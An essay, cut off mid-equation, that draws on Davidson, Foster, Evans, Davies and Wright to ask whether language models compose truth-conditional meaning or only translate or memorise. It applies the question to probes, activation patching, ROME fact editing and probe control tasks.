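# Telling compositional truth-conditional meaning from memorised translation inside language models

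## What separates a truth theory from a translation manual, and both from a stored list?

A person can know that the French sentence "La neige est blanche" translates the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" without understanding either. A bilingual friend may have told her, or she may have memorised a table of paired sentences. When shown the German, she will write the correct French every time, but she doesn't know that either sentence is about snow.

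Large language models translate and paraphrase fluently, but their output doesn't show how they do it. A model might work out what a sentence means from its words and the way they combine, or it might retrieve an entry stored for that one sentence, which is lookup. As the example of the person with the table shows, a system might also have excellent rules for getting from one expression to another while nothing in it bears on when any of those expressions is true. Researchers can now inspect and alter a model's internal states, and most of their tests concern how a model combines parts. Philosophers of language separated truth conditions from translation long before such models existed, in a dispute about what a person must know to understand a language.

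The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) started much of that dispute. Speakers have finite minds, yet they understand indefinitely many new sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he reasoned that nobody could learn a language unless the meaning of each sentence came from a finite number of operations on a finite stock of expressions. A theory of meaning for a language ought to show how this happens. Davidson proposed, as Heck summarises it in *Meaning and Truth-Conditions*, that a theory of truth may give us what we want from a theory of meaning. He took the form of the theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how a finite set of clauses can fix the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences.

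### Six axioms for a fragment of French

Ludwig (2017), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, gives a truth theory for a small fragment of French with two names, a verb that takes one name ("dort", sleeps), a verb that takes two ("aime", loves), a phrase for negation and the word "et" (and). Each of these expressions has one axiom. In the lightly reworded version below, "true" is short for "true in this fragment", and "+" joins expressions in the order shown.

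- A1. "Claudine" refers to Claudine.
- A2. "Robert" refers to Robert.
- A3. A name N + "dort" is true if and only if what N refers to is sleeping.
- A4. A name N + "aime" + a name M is true if and only if what N refers to loves what M refers to.
- A5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" + a sentence S is true if and only if it is not the case that S is true.
- A6. A sentence S + "et" + a sentence R is true if and only if S is true and R is true.

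The names and verbs alone make six sentences, two with "dort" and four with "aime", including "Robert aime Robert". Negation and "et" can apply to sentences that already contain them, so the whole fragment has infinitely many sentences.

Ludwig allows three moves in a proof: applying a general axiom to a particular case, replacing "what the name refers to" with the thing it refers to, and replacing one side of an "if and only if" with the other. The sentence "Claudine dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Robert aime Claudine", for example, needs all six axioms.

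1. By A6, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Claudine dort" is true and "Ce n'est pas le cas que Robert aime Claudine" is true.
2. By A3, "Claudine dort" is true if and only if what "Claudine" refers to is sleeping.
3. By A1, that comes to: "Claudine dort" is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping.
4. By A5, "Ce n'est pas le cas que Robert aime Claudine" is true if and only if it is not the case that "Robert aime Claudine" is true.
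5. By A4, "Robert aime Claudine" is true if and only if what "Robert" refers to loves what "Claudine" refers to.
6. By A2 and A1, "Robert aime Claudine" is true if and only if Robert loves Claudine.
7. Putting line 6 into line 4: "Ce n'est pas le cas que Robert aime Claudine" is true if and only if it is not the case that Robert loves Claudine.
8. Putting lines 3 and 7 into line 1: "Claudine dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Robert aime Claudine" is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping and it is not the case that Robert loves Claudine.

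Line 8 is a T-sentence, a theorem of the form "s is true in L if and only if p". L is the object language, the language being described, and p is a sentence of the metalanguage, the language the theorist writes in, which here is English. No axiom is specific to the object-language sentence in line 8. The proof uses A1 at line 3, where Claudine is the sleeper, and again at line 6, where she is the one Robert may or may not love, and a proof for any other sentence containing her name would use it too.

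T-sentences look trivial when English describes English, as in "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Their content is easier to see when the sentence on the left is French. The left side then mentions a French sentence, in quotation marks, and the right side uses English words to talk about two people. A line in a translation manual mentions a sentence on each side, both in quotation marks.

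Tarski's test for a truth theory, Convention T, requires the theory to entail, for every sentence of the object language, a T-sentence whose right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. Ludwig meets this requirement by stipulating that each axiom gives the reference or the truth conditions of an expression in words that translate it, as "is sleeping" translates "dort". A truth theory that meets this condition on its axioms is interpretive. If the axioms are interpretive and a proof uses only the three moves, the T-sentence it proves is also interpretive, and we can infer "s means that p" from "s is true if and only if p".

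### What a manual leaves out

A translation manual pairs expressions with expressions, but it need not be a list. It can have rules that build the German for a long French sentence from the German for its parts. Such rules let it cover infinitely many sentences from a finite base, as the six axioms do. What, then, does the truth theory have that a good manual lacks?

Ludwig argues that a manual falls short for two reasons. First, the woman with the table can know everything a manual states and understand neither language. This holds however many rules the manual has, since each rule is about expressions and she need only recognise their shapes. Second, even recursive translation rules need not reveal the semantic structure of either language. For example, "Ce n'est pas le cas que Claudine dort et Robert dort" can be built by joining the two short sentences with "et" and then negating the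 result, or by negating "Claudine dort" and then adding "et Robert dort". If both people are awake, the sentence is true when built the first way and false when built the second way. A manual that translates phrase by phrase into English gives "It is not the case that Claudine is sleeping and Robert is sleeping" in both cases. This translation faithfully preserves the ambiguity, but a user could keep producing it without noticing that the sentence has two readings. In the truth theory, the two readings have different proofs, which apply A5 and A6 in different orders and lead to different truth conditions.

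### Foster's objection

Davidson wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth, so he could not take translation for granted, as Convention T does. He therefore weakened the test to require only that the T-sentences be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a T-sentence can then pass without giving the meaning of the sentence it describes. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence does not mean that grass is green.

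Davidson replied that a theory has to derive its T-sentences from axioms about words, so one that matched "Schnee" with grass would give the wrong truth conditions for other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee" said by a German speaker pointing at a snowdrift. He also held that T-sentences are laws of an empirical theory, so they have to hold in hypothetical circumstances too. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true if grass turned brown tomorrow.

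In 1976 the philosopher J. A. Foster showed that a theory can meet the demand for structure and still get meanings wrong. Soames (1992), in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, illustrates the objection with an Italian sentence about Florence, but it also applies to Ludwig's French. We can add an irrelevant truth to A3, so that it reads: a name + "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping and arithmetic is incomplete. ("Incomplete" here means that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list proves every arithmetical truth, as Gödel showed.) The altered theory is as finite and compositional as the old one, and all its T-sentences are true. Yet anyone who learned French from it would take remarks about sleepers to be partly about mathematical logic. Appealing to laws doesn't rule out the altered theory, because arithmetic is necessarily incomplete, so the altered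 T-sentences hold in all the same possible circumstances as the originals.

Foster then granted that Davidson could have an interpretive theory, but argued that knowing what it states is still not enough to understand a language. In Soames's version of the argument, Maria knows everything that such a theory states about a fragment of Italian, including that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also believes that the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. Her belief is consistent with the theory, because the theory does not state what sentences mean. Even if she were only unsure which of the two meanings was right, she would not understand the sentence.

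Davidson answered that Maria also needs to know that her theory meets the constraints that make it translational. She can then argue from the T-sentence to the meaning. Soames reconstructs her argument in six steps and finds several weak points, one of which concerns surplus theorems. A theory that entails "s is true if and only if p" also entails "s is true if and only if p and q" for any theorem q. Maria can know that one of these T-sentences gives a translation without knowing which one. Ludwig's limit on proofs solves this problem because his three moves provide no way to add q.

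Soames's other complaint is harder to answer. He argues that truth plays no part in Maria's argument. She needs an Italian sentence paired with a sentence that she understands and knows to be its translation, and it does not matter how she came by the pair. If "true" is replaced with "false" throughout the French theory, the theory entails that "Claudine dort" is false if and only if Claudine is sleeping. That theorem is wrong, but the inference to what "Claudine dort" means goes through exactly as before. If so, a translation manual would have served as well. Speaks (2006) also uses this comparison against Davidson's programme in *Truth theories, translation manuals, and theories of meaning*.

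Ludwig answers by separating the meaning theory from the truth theory. On his account, the meaning theory is a body of knowledge about the truth theory. It includes what the axioms are, what each of them states, that they are interpretive, which rules of proof apply and which theorems count. Someone who knows what the axioms state understands the metalanguage, which the user of a translation manual need not do. She can also follow each proof and see what every word contributes to the truth conditions. The swap of "true" for "false" keeps the pairing of sentences intact but makes the account of "et" wrong, because a conjunction can be false when only one of its parts is. So Soames seems right that the final step to meaning could start from any reliable pairing, and Ludwig seems right that a pairing would not explain how the sentence comes to have its truth conditions.

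Miguel Hoeltje, another philosopher, objected to this answer, arguing that someone can know what a whole axiom means without knowing what its parts do. Ludwig illustrates the problem with an axiom written in Serbian. A reader who learns only what the whole axiom means may not know which word means "is sleeping". To repair the answer, Ludwig adds knowledge of the metalanguage's grammar, which lets the reader match the words one by one.

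He also concedes a limit that no repair removes. A3 explains "dort" only to somebody who already understands "is sleeping" and knows that one translates the other, so part of the manual objection still stands. Explicit statements of meaning have the same problem. If we name the proposition that Claudine is sleeping "Bob", then "Claudine dort" means Bob, and a person could know that without understanding the French. Of Ludwig's examples, the axiom for "je" (I) does best, because it gives the rule that the word refers to whoever is speaking, without using a synonym. He thinks a deeper explanation has to relate sentences to the parts they play in communication. Soames, arguing from the opposite side, had come to a similar view. He held that no theory of meaning, whatever its form, can explain understanding, because people often know what a sentence means only through understanding it.

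Soames argues that if speakers carried a truth theory in some internal code, it could help them understand French only if they already understood the code. But if they did, a mechanical mapping from French sentences into the code would be enough, and that mapping need not take the form of a truth theory. David Lewis had made a related complaint, that translating sentences into a formal code is not yet semantics. Soames's argument also applies to language models, where the code would consist of vectors of numbers. A researcher could find a perfectly orderly mapping from sentences to vectors and still not know whether the vectors have anything to do with truth.

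### Two distinctions and four combinations

Whether sentence meanings are composed or listed is independent of whether they are given as truth conditions or translations. The six French sentences without negation or "et" are enough to show this.

| | Truth conditions | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Composed** | A name + "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping (with axioms for "aime" and for each name) | To translate a name + "dort", write the German for the name, then "schläft" (with rules for "aime" and for each name) |
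| **Listed** | "Claudine dort" is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping; "Robert dort" is true if and only if Robert is sleeping; and four more entries | "Claudine dort" goes with "Claudine schläft"; "Robert dort" goes with "Robert schläft"; and four more entries |

Glanzberg points out in *The Concept of Truth* that, for a finite language, a list of all the T-sentences joined by "and" satisfies Convention T, Tarski's test for a theory of truth. Gareth Evans's imaginary language has a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates, so its truth conditions can be either listed or derived from axioms about the words. A list is impossible only when the language is infinite.

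As the vocabulary grows, a list needs more new entries than a compositional system needs new rules. Adding a third name, "Marie", raises the number of sentences from six to twelve. The composed truth theory needs one new axiom, while the list of T-sentences needs six new entries. Similarly, the recursive translation manual needs one new rule, while the list of translations needs six new pairs. So if a system learns a new name from a single example and then handles all the new sentences correctly, that is some evidence that it composes, but it doesn't show whether the system assigns truth conditions or translates, because a recursive manual generalises just as well.

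Correct translation does not show which column a system belongs in either. A system with an interpretive truth theory for French and another for German, both in the same metalanguage, could translate by looking for a German sentence whose T-sentence has the same right-hand side. A system with a manual would map one string directly to the other. Only the truth theory connects the sentence to Claudine. If she wakes up, a person who understands the T-sentence and can see her knows that "Claudine dort" has become false, while a person who has only the manual knows just that "Claudine schläft" still translates it.

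A compositional truth theory differs from memorised translation in two respects. It builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts instead of storing it whole, and it gives truth conditions instead of a translation. Discussions of language models often contrast the two as if they were the only candidates, which overlooks the cases that differ in just one respect. An experiment may show convincingly that a model has one reusable state for each word and each way of combining words, and doesn't look sentences up, yet the model may still only be composing translations. Evidence of composition alone therefore does not show that the model represents truth conditions. Conversely, a stored entry for a whole sentence could concern what makes the sentence true.

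### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that may be thousands of numbers long. The model looks up embeddings in a table, but this is compatible with composition because the token "Robert" has the same embedding in every sentence that contains it. A lookup that was an alternative to composition would need an entry for the whole sentence.

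The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position the model computes how much weight to give to that token and to each of the tokens before it, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on one position at a time. If x is the vector at some position, and one leaves out some rescaling, a layer computes

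x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Both parts add to the vector rather than replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the numbers in the embeddings, the attention and the MLPs to make the token that came next in the training text more probable.

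Nobody writes axioms or dictionary entries into a language model. When a model reads "Claudine aime Robert", attention can carry information about "Claudine" and "aime" to the position of "Robert", where an MLP can process it all together. This architecture could implement something like A4, a rule that yields only German words, or a stored response to that exact sentence.

To find out which of these a model has learned, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as who loves whom in "Claudine aime Robert". The logit lens takes the residual stream at an earlier layer and converts it into token scores using the model's own final step, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers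 run the model on two inputs, say "Claudine aime Robert" and "Robert aime Claudine", copy the activations at a chosen layer and position from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

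## If the outputs are the same, what could make one theory the one inside?

When two theories of a model predict the same outputs, probes and patching can favour one over the other only if something other than the outputs makes it right. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty about grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin, the other a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of strings as English sentences, and that the boys from both schools end up sounding alike.

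Both grammars fit every boy's speech, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only half of the boys. Guiding is causal, and in Quine's sense a rule guides a person only if he knows it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something between fitting rules and being guided by them. They held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and may implicitly have one of two equivalent grammars in mind rather than the other. Quine was willing to be convinced, but he asked what would count as evidence. Suppose one grammar divides the string "ABC" into "AB" and "C", while the other divides it into "A" and "BC". Checking which strings people accept can't show which division is right, because both grammars allow the same strings. We can't ask the speakers either,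 because we don't yet know what our question means. Quine argued that if the claim makes sense at all, it has to connect with something else that speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, such as accepting some transformations or inferences and not others.

Testing more inputs settles many easier cases, but it doesn't meet Quine's challenge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that labels cats and dogs correctly. It may use the ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) or the pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs), and we could find out which by showing it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. No such test can distinguish extensionally equivalent rules, because they give the same output for every input.

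### A hundred axioms or twenty

In 1981, the British philosopher Gareth Evans addressed the challenge for theories of meaning, using a language of ten names and ten predicates. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out competing theories of this language. The list has one hundred axioms, each giving the truth condition of one sentence. The compositional theory has twenty-one. Ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates are true of, and one says that a sentence combining a name with a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of the thing named. A third theory builds this last rule into the predicate axioms, as A3 does for "dort" in the French fragment, so it needs only twenty axioms. All three theories entail the same hundred T-sentences, which cover every sentence in the language.

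Evans rejected the proposal that a speaker believes the axioms of one theory and not those of the others. Wright explains why with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but depending on what else she believes and wants, she may also hide it from her children, serve it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so calling its state a belief adds nothing. A speaker's grasp of an axiom about the name "a" is like the rat's state because she uses it only to form judgements about sentences that contain "a".

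Evans therefore treated tacit knowledge of a theory as a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. In Wright's statement of the account, slightly simplified, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if and only if she has a disposition such that:

for every predicate P, if she tacitly knows that P is true of exactly the things that are so-and-so, and she hears P combined with "a", then she judges that the sentence is true if and only if John is so-and-so.

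The account of a predicate has the same form. If "F" is the word for bald, a speaker has a single disposition that covers any name. When she tacitly knows what the name refers to, she is disposed to judge that the name combined with "F" is true if and only if that thing is bald.

Saying that a speaker has a disposition for each expression doesn't by itself separate the theories, because someone who has memorised the list makes all the same judgements. She judges all ten sentences containing "a" correctly, so in a weak sense she also has the disposition for "a". Evans replied that he meant dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, in which a disposition is an underlying state that causes the pattern of judgements. The list then requires a hundred states, one per sentence, while the compositional theory requires twenty. Two of those twenty help explain the speaker's response to any given sentence,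 and each helps explain her responses to ten sentences.

Two speakers who agree on all hundred sentences may therefore differ in how they came to understand them and in how they would lose that understanding. Wright reports that Evans allowed both kinds of evidence. Ten sentences are enough to use each of the twenty words once, so a speaker with one state per word could learn the words from those ten and understand the other ninety. A speaker with a list would still have ninety entries to learn. If illness or forgetting then destroyed the state for one name, the compositional speaker would lose ten sentences, whereas the speaker with a list would lose one sentence for each entry destroyed. If the compositional speaker lost the states for one name and one predicate, she would lose nineteen sentences, because one sentence contains both.

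Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would settle which theory is the one inside. Wright answered that the evidence about learning and loss would decide which account of the brain we accepted. An account of a language model's workings depends less on that kind of evidence, because a researcher can read and change every number in the network and does not have to infer its causal structure from its history.

 

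The philosopher Martin Davies added that how a speaker revises her judgements is also evidence. Suppose the speaker finds out that "a" refers to Jack, not John. If she uses a single state for "a" to interpret all ten sentences containing it, changing that state changes her judgements about all ten and doesn't affect the other ninety. If she uses a list with a separate entry for each sentence, changing one entry changes her judgement about only that sentence, and she still takes the other nine to be about John until she corrects them too.

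Revision can even separate the two compositional theories. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, a 2020 blog post, credits this use of revision to Davies. If speakers started to use every sentence ironically, combining a name with a predicate would mean that the predicate is false of the thing named. In the theory with twenty-one axioms, one change to the rule of combination would alter all hundred sentences. In the theory with twenty, each predicate's axiom contains its own copy of the rule, so the same result would take ten changes, each altering ten sentences.

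### Wright's objections and Davies's reply

Wright found that Evans's definitions are circular. They define the disposition for a name in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and the disposition for a predicate in terms of tacit knowledge of names. Wright grants that this matches how we ordinarily think about understanding words, and that the circularity may be harmless if nobody is trying to introduce the ideas from scratch. But a description of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do and when it will show itself. Evans's description of either kind does this only for a reader who already understands the other.

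In 1987 Davies avoided the circle by describing relations between whole sentences. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter about how people understand pictures, sets out his proposal. If the axioms that give the meanings of some sentences also give the meaning of a further sentence, and a speaker tacitly knows the theory, then the states that explain her judgements about the original sentences must together be enough to explain her judgement about the further one. For example, the axioms needed for "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also give the meanings of "Harry is happy" and "John is sad". The states that explain her understanding of the first pair must therefore be enough to explain her understanding of the second, even if she has never heard those sentences. This definition doesn't have to say what the disposition for "Harry" is.

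Wright also asked why evidence about causes should favour a theory about reference and truth at all, and this repair doesn't answer that question. One could instead keep the list of a hundred T-sentences and add a remark that isn't about meaning, such as that a single state helps explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". The blog post reports a reply by the philosopher Alexander Miller that a theory which has to yield the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state.

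Miller's reply works for human speakers, whose judgements about truth conditions Evans took for granted. It helps less with a language model, because whether the model's outputs express such judgements is an open question. A recursive translation manual generalises to new sentences as well as a truth theory does, and it would also match the twenty axioms when part of the language is lost or revised. A user of the manual who lost one name would lose ten translations, and changing one entry would change ten.

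### A list that breaks down like a theory

Davies then found a counterexample to his own proposal. Suppose a person has only a list of sentence meanings, stored in a hundred compartments in her brain, each holding an explicit statement of what one sentence means. By coincidence, the compartments form a square, with all the sentences that share a name in one row and all those that share a predicate in one column. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns.

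If the supply to a row fails, she no longer understands any of the ten sentences containing that row's name, and if the supply to a column fails, she loses the ten containing that column's predicate. Anyone studying her losses would take her for a speaker with one state per word. She also passes Davies's test, because her understanding of "Harry is sad" depends partly on the supply to the "Harry" row, her understanding of "John is happy" depends partly on the supply to the "is happy" column, and those two supplies together keep the compartment for "Harry is happy" working.

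Evidence about learning could mislead in the same way. If the compartments were already full, hearing a word for the first time might only open the supply to its row or column. She would then be gaining access to existing entries, but she would seem to be working out new sentences from familiar words.

To remedy this, Davies added a condition about revision. The states behind a speaker's judgements must also explain why, when she revises her judgement about one sentence, she makes corresponding revisions to others. The person with the compartments fails this condition, because changing what is written about Harry in one compartment leaves the other nine in its row unchanged.

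| What the speaker has | Sentences lost when one shared part or entry fails | Sentences changed when one stored item changes |
|---|---|---|
| One state per word | 10 | 10 |
| A list with separate supplies | 1 | 1 |
| A list with supplies shared by row and column | 10 | 1 |

The supply keeps the entries usable but carries no information about their content, so damage to it can look like damage to an axiom. The same risk arises when researchers disable part of a language model and find that the model now fails on every sentence containing some word. That part may have stored the word's contribution, or the model may have needed it to reach separate entries. A better test is to change the content of a state and check whether the right outputs change in the right way. Interchange interventions do this by replacing a state with the one that a different input would have produced.

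*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that the condition on revision permanently closes the gap, because Davies had only tied the theory more closely to the causal structure, and someone might invent a version of the nutrient story for revision too. Such a story isn't hard to construct. The person with the compartments could have a clerk who rewrites the other nine entries about Harry whenever one changes. She would then revise systematically while still using a list to understand each sentence. There would be real sharing, but only in how she updates her entries, not in how she uses them. An experimenter who altered one compartment directly, and tested her before the clerk rewrote the others, would find that her understanding of only one sentence had changed. Researchers can do this with a language model by changing an internal state during a single run, without retraining the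 network.

The blog post also concludes that tacit knowledge, on this account, isn't a form of knowledge, because it has no connection with a speaker's reasons or concepts. That may well be right, but one shared state differs from ten separate ones whether or not we call them knowledge.

### Can a neural network have such states?

In 1990 Davies applied his account to connectionist networks, the predecessors of today's language models. As Budding explains, Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicitly representing a rule, as a program with a database of statements does, and merely conforming to it, which Quine called "fitting". Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge.

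Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. Causal systematicity requires that when several input-output transitions share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system helps to produce all of them. Davies called such a mechanism a causal common factor. Syntactic structure, in a sense unrelated to grammar, requires that the inputs sharing the pattern also share a physical property that makes the system treat them alike.

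Budding illustrates the conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". To be causally systematic, it needs one mechanism behind all its answers about the Eiffel Tower and another behind all its answers about the Brandenburg Gate. To have syntactic structure, it needs something like a unit or pattern of activity that is present whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers without meeting either condition.

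Davies denied that networks with distributed representations, which represent each thing as a pattern across many units, have syntactic structure. The pattern for a word shifts with its context, so "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". There may therefore be no property that all inputs about coffee share, and without one, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle them all.

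Wright's own proposal was more lenient. He compared the theorist of meaning to someone explaining how pigeons find their way home, who first works out a program that would do the job and then asks how the bird embodies it. Wright saw no reason why the bird's states should match the program's axioms one to one. On this view, a distributed network could count as embodying a theory of meaning, but Wright admitted that someone would first have to clarify what it is for a system to embody information.

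Budding keeps Davies's first two conditions and weakens the third. Her third condition requires only that the model map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space, so that it can detect their similarity and process them through a shared mechanism. The inputs need not share an identical property. She attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which gives words with similar meanings similar vectors.

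For single words, though, a transformer meets even Davies's strict condition at the input, because a token has the same embedding in every sentence. The context-dependence he worried about arises in later layers, where attention adds information from other words. Budding needs the weaker condition mainly because paraphrases can express the same fact in different words.

Similar embeddings are also weak evidence of shared processing. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "Paris" and "Berlin" may have similar embeddings because they share many contexts. The toy network still has to keep its answers about the two cities separate. Whether a mechanism helps produce an answer is a yes-or-no question, which a degree of similarity doesn't settle. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, and she bases her argument on experiments that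 intervene on the model.

She counts the condition of semantic description as met because the inputs and outputs are words, which conventionally refer to things. But the entries in a translation manual meet it for the same reason. A model could therefore satisfy all three conditions because of its human users' conventions, even if nothing inside it relates words to what they are about.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

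Budding relies mainly on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They began with causal tracing, in which they corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The MLPs in the middle layers turned out to be important.

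Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs act as key-value stores. The key is a vector that the model forms at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"), and the value is a vector carrying properties of the subject, such as its location. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the weights so that the same key retrieves a new value that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

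The arithmetic shows why such an edit might spread. Let W be the matrix of weights under edit, k the key and v* the new value. Before the edit the key retrieves Wk. A rank-one edit adds a matrix made from one column and one row:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

The edited weights give W′k = v*, as intended. For any other key q they give

W′q = Wq + (uᵀq)(v* − Wk)

If a paraphrase produces nearly the same key, uᵀq is close to 1 and the paraphrase gets nearly the whole change. The value for a sentence about another building barely changes if its key makes uᵀq close to 0.

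Meng and colleagues measured generalisation, which is how well an edit carries over to other ways of expressing the fact, and specificity, which is how far it leaves unrelated facts alone. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, though neither was perfect. She takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited MLP acts as a causal common factor. When an edit didn't carry over to other phrasings, or changed unrelated facts, it may have missed the common factor. Alternatively, the network may use the same units for several purposes, in which case its common factors would have no clear boundaries.

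An edit can also affect more than paraphrases of the edited fact. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to place the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Generalisation and specificity don't measure how often such consequences follow. A thorough revision would also change which country the tower is in and which river is nearby, but a model could score perfectly on both measures while still placing the tower in France.

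In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues cast doubt on the link between the experiment's causal tracing and its editing. According to Budding, they replicated the results and found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at those causal tracing had identified. Tracing may show where a fact is stored without showing the best place to change it. Budding concludes that tracing may not reliably locate causal common factors, which might also extend over several layers.

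The finding also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of a shared store. Suppose a model had memorised a separate answer for each sentence about the tower's location and used those answers in its later layers. All the sentences contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so a strong new value inserted at "Tower" in an earlier layer could push every answer towards "Rome". The edit would generalise well even though the original answers had no common source. Davies's condition concerns revising the states that originally explained the speaker's judgements, but ROME may instead add a new state that overrides them. The evidence would be stronger if the only way to make a change spread across the sentences were to change the state that produced "Paris".

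Even if Budding is right about ROME, her common factors are not axioms about words. The factor for the Eiffel Tower's location is shared by many ways of expressing one fact. A model could have a separate factor for every fact it can state, with nothing in common between the tower's location and its height, and each factor would pass her test. The model would then have a list of facts rather than a list of sentences. Editing the tower's location in the model also doesn't change what any sentence means. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true if and only if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, both before and after the edit. The edit changes whether the model treats the sentence as true.

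To test for an axiom about the name, a researcher would have to change what "the Eiffel Tower" contributes to every sentence that contains it. If the name then referred to the Brandenburg Gate, the model's answers about location, height, age and material should all change together, while its answers about the Louvre should stay the same.

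## How much of what a probe finds is in the model, and how much in the probe?

Before researchers can change what a name contributes inside a model, they have to find the state that carries it, and they usually start with a probe. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents who loves whom. They run it, without changing its weights, on thousands of sentences like "Claudine aime Robert" and save the residual-stream vector at the last word of each. They label each vector with the name of the lover and train a classifier, the probe, on most of them. The probe's accuracy is the share of the held-out vectors that it labels correctly.

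The simplest probe is linear. From a vector h it computes a score for each label,

scores = Ah + b

and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers in A and b. An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores, so it can learn more complicated relations.

High accuracy does not show whether the model or the probe computed the answer. The vector may already contain the answer, in which case the probe only reads it off. But the vector may record only the words and their order, and the probe may have learned from its labels that the name before "aime" is the lover. It would then get the held-out sentences right too, by applying something like axiom A4, which the researchers had trained into it.

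### Random labels and short codes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn without help from the model. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb. For their control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. No linguistic regularity connects words to these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

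selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (or "selectivity") of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

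Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because they can identify individual words in it more easily.

Selectivity measures a probe's capacity to memorise words, not its capacity to interpret them. The rule that the lover's name comes first takes hardly any memory, so a probe too small to learn thousands of random tags might still learn it. A highly selective probe may therefore be doing the interpreting itself. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. This method scored 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the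 same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned whether success on random tags always comes from the probe.

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, and researchers now often adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the paper's main probes beat it.

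Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice sends the first small block of labels without compressing them. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels, the total is

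codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label)

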